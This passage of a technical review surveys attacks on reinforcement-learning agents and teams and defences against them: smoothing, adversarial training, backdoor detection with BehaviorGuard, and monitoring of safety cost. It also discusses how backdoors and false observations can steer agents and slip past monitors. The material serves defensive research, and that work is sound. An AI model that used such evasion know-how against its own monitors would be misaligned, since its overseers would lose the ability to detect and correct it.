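When nobody attacked them, the arms earned more reward with time-discounted smoothing than with uniform smoothing on all ten tasks, by an average of 28.2%. Gains of 96.5% and 82.5% on two tasks raised this average considerably, and the median gain was about 13%. The largest gain was on the drawer task where the defence failed, and without that task the average is 20.6%.

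Part of the advantage may also come from using the same $\lambda$ for both methods. Uniform smoothing at a third of the standard strength protected the arm just as well against the attack that tries to open the window, and it narrowed the gap in normal reward from 7% to about 4%. But weaker uniform smoothing left the arm exposed to the attack that tries to open the drawer, and there the time-discounted version offered a better compromise.

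Even the time-discounted version can lower reward substantially. A robot arm that had learned to unlock a door earned a reward of 4,690 without a defence and 2,769 with it, a loss of 41%.

Smoothing also protected single agents against reward-degradation attacks. In these tests, Yamabe and colleagues attacked fully trained simulated robots and measured the robots' own reward:

| Robot | No defence, under attack | Uniform smoothing, under attack | Time-discounted, under attack |
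|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 850 | 3,318 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 160 | 2,826 | 2,981 |
| Hopper | 820 | 1,579 | 1,345 |

In the opposite experiment, where the attacker wanted moderately trained robots to run faster, time-discounted smoothing made the attack much less effective. It cut the highest HalfCheetah reward under attack from 4,023 to 2,606, which was still above the 1,970 the defended robot normally earned.

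### When the defender knows the target

Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training can help against targeted attacks on single agents. Their two methods use RAT, the attack that learns its target from preferences. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a RAT attacker. RAT-WocaR trains the agent to limit the reward of the attacker's intention policy, without training an attacker against the agent.

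The table gives the resulting agents' average reward over three attacks, RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. This appears to be the agents' own reward, so higher numbers mean better protection.

| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door lock | 545 | 497 | 668 | 607 |
| door unlock | 385 | 389 | 615 | 559 |
| faucet open | 522 | 466 | 465 | 1,541 |
| faucet close | 825 | 538 | 947 | 2,052 |

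RAT-WocaR did better than both older methods on every task, and RAT-ATLA did better on three. The improvement was less consistent against RAT alone. On the faucet-close task, agents trained with ordinary ATLA earned 1,362 under RAT, compared with 1,048 for RAT-ATLA and 1,369 for RAT-WocaR.

These rewards are also low for Meta-World, where the undefended arms in Yamabe and colleagues' experiments normally earned between 3,800 and 4,900. If the scoring is comparable, most of the agents still failed at their tasks. An agent's own reward does not measure how often the attacker achieved the target behaviour.

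The two sets of results are compatible because the defenders trained against different attackers. Yamabe and colleagues' adversarially trained agents had trained against attackers that aimed for a low return, but were tested against attackers with a different goal. Bai and colleagues' agents trained against an attacker with a target. If that target resembled the one in the test, the agents had already learned to resist the false observations that mattered most.

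A defender who does not know the attacker's target can use smoothing, but has to reduce the agent's sensitivity even where the attacker could not exploit it. The obvious next experiment is to train an agent against attacks with one target and test it against attacks with another. If protection carried over, defenders could train against a list of likely targets and expect some benefit against others.

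### What the theorem implies for a team

Yamabe and colleagues proved and tested their theorem for single agents. The extension to teams in this section is a mathematical derivation that has not been tested experimentally.

When each agent draws its action independently, the probability of a joint action is a product. The logarithm in the divergence turns this product into a sum, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^i) \,\|\, \pi^i(\cdot \mid \hat{s}^i)\big).$$

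Only the attacked agents, $\mathcal{M}$, contribute, because the others still respond normally to each situation.

Suppose smoothing keeps every agent's divergence below $\kappa$ for all permitted false observations. With $m$ attacked agents, the tighter form of the theorem gives

$$G \le \bar{R}\,\sqrt{\frac{2m\kappa}{1-\gamma}} .$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.0005$, the attacker's gain is at most 32% of $\bar{R}$ with one attacked agent and 63% with four. With ten, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any protection. To keep the same limit as the number of attacked agents grows, the defender must reduce each agent's divergence by the same factor, so each of ten agents would need a divergence ten times smaller than a single agent would.

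The formula also covers an attacker who coordinates the false observations, for instance by using one coin toss to choose them for the whole team. The team's actions are then no longer independent, but averaging over the coin toss cannot raise the divergence above the largest value for any one set of false observations. If agents have memory, $\kappa$ must also account for false observations they have already stored.

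Attacking four times as many agents doubles this bound but makes Zhu and colleagues' one-step bound for safety cost sixteen times as large. The two bounds use different measures of the agents' sensitivity, so comparing them does not show which attack is more dangerous.

The bound also treats all targets alike, although smoothing would affect them differently. Suppose an attacker can redirect each of ten robots to the wrong door 80% of the time, independently, and smoothing reduces this to 40%. The chance that all ten go to the wrong door falls from 11% to 0.01%, but the chance that they split up rises from 89% to 99%. If the team earns reward only when everyone uses the same door, this smoothing almost eliminates the steering but lowers the return further. To keep the robots together in at least 90% of episodes, smoothing would have to reduce the attacker's success rate with each robot to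 about 1%.

### Defences tested on teams

Most recent defences for teams use adversarial training and are designed to preserve return. WALL trains a team against the Wolfpack attack, which targets one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it. Lee and colleagues compare WALL with their own method, which trains a team against their interaction-breaking attack.

That attack cuts two groups of agents off from each other by hiding information and replacing actions. During training, the method picks the groups at random for each episode and raises the maximum probability of replacing an action as the team gets better at its task. Lee and colleagues prove that training under these attacks is equivalent to training in an ordinary environment with different rules, so an existing algorithm such as QMIX can train the team.

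They tested the trained teams in six StarCraft battles with several kinds of interference:

- random changes to observations and actions
- observation changes calculated from gradients
- two attacks that choose actions with low estimated value, one of them Wolfpack
- their own interaction-breaking attack
- battles in which one or two units were missing or all units started with less health.

Teams trained with WALL, or against gradient-based observation attacks, often did well against the attack they had trained against, but their win rates dropped sharply under the interaction-breaking attack. The new method was more robust across attacks. With one unit missing, its teams won 88.4% of battles between eight Marines a side, but only 38.5% when the training attack used gradient-based changes instead of hidden information.

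The trained teams had learned new ways to cooperate. When a unit was in trouble, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. If an attack drove the medical unit away, wounded units went to it for treatment and then returned to the fight.

All these tests measured whether the team won. No attacker in them tried to make the team do something specific, so the protection might not extend to steering. Agents that rely less on their teammates could be harder to mislead through one another. But the new responses could also give an attacker more ways to steer the agents, for example by making wounded units believe that the medical unit is somewhere else.

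The comparison also included ERNIE, an earlier method that smooths a team's policies. In principle, ERNIE is a better candidate for resisting steering because it directly limits changes in behaviour. It won fewer battles than the interaction-breaking method in these tests, but that is weak evidence of how well it would resist being steered towards a chosen target.

### Detecting backdoors from behaviour

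Smoothing that protects against false observations does not remove a behaviour that an attacker trained into the policy. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for such backdoors in the probabilities of an agent's actions. They reason that training a policy to obey a hidden trigger also slightly distorts its behaviour when the trigger is absent.

For single agents, the method first records how the action probabilities vary in clean runs. It then calculates a drift score at each step:

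$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 .$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If a robot's probability of moving forward normally has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a current probability of 0.9 adds 4.5 to the score. To decide whether a policy has a backdoor, the method combines the average score over an episode with the share of steps that have unusual scores.

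The method can also intervene while the agent is running. After five high scores in a row, it half the time replaces the agent's action with the most common action at that step in clean runs. Yu and colleagues adapt the same idea for teams.

On cooperative teams, they tested it against MARNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a particular visual texture. The table gives win rates.

| Team | Clean | Backdoor active, no defence | Backdoor active, BehaviorGuard |
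|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

SHINE, an older defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, did slightly better than BehaviorGuard on the QMIX team (98.6%) and worse on the COMA team (88.1%). BehaviorGuard had a clearer advantage when the trigger was a sequence of actions by several agents, as in BLAST, recovering 95% of the lost performance compared with 84% for SHINE.

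SHINE and BehaviorGuard differed most against a backdoor attack that limits its changes to the training rewards. SHINE recovered 72% of the lost performance, while BehaviorGuard recovered all of it. Yu and colleagues explain that such attacks suppress the reward anomalies that older defences rely on. A detector based on behaviour doesn't depend on the attack lowering the reward, so it could in principle find both backdoors that steer the team and those that only lower its reward.

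The evidence on defending against steering is more limited. In tests on single agents playing Atari games, BehaviorGuard handled backdoors with a chosen target action more consistently than backdoors without one. But the tests again measured success by recovered reward, which would not reveal a harmful action that did not lower the agent's reward.

The method also needs trustworthy clean runs, which a buyer who has only the suspect policy may not have. Replacing an action with the usual one for that step makes sense if episodes unfold in much the same way. In a warehouse where the requested shelves change every time, a given step may have no usual action. Yu and colleagues note that the baseline may need recalibrating when opponents or policies change, and they have not tested the method against attackers who adapt to the detector.

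BehaviorGuard may not help against observation attacks, where the policy is clean. A robot that perceives a clear aisle and drives into it is responding normally, so its action probabilities may look ordinary.

### Monitoring safety cost beside reward

Zhu and colleagues propose monitoring a team's safety cost together with its reward, and looking for cases where the cost rises while the reward stays normal. They also suggest comparing the observed cost with the critic's prediction. They did not build or test such a monitor. As support, they cite earlier work that detected attacks on a running agent from inconsistencies between its actions and its value estimates.

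The attack results provide some indirect evidence about whether monitoring safety cost would reveal an attack. The MAPPO-Lag team normally had no safety cost, so even a simple monitor would probably have detected the attack on three of its agents. The attack on one HASAC-Lag agent would be harder to detect, because it raised the cost from 26.9 to 35.3, with a standard deviation of 10.4. If that standard deviation measures variation between episodes, an operator would need to average about seven episodes before the increase reached two standard errors.

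A monitor also needs information that the attacker has not altered. If false observations hide a nearby robot, a critic that receives them will predict a low safety cost, and a violation counter that uses them will record no violations. If a separate proximity sensor records three near-collisions, the operator can see that the prediction was wrong. The operator also has to keep the critic running after training.

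Random noise would set off the same alarm, because it almost doubled the MACPO team's safety cost. A monitor based on cost therefore could not distinguish a faulty sensor from an attack. For safety this may not matter much, since the robots should slow down or stop in either case.

The proposal covers only harms for which the designers have written a rule. An attacker who steers delivery robots past a particular shop may break no safety rule and barely lower the team's reward. The operator would have to monitor the robots' routes to notice this.
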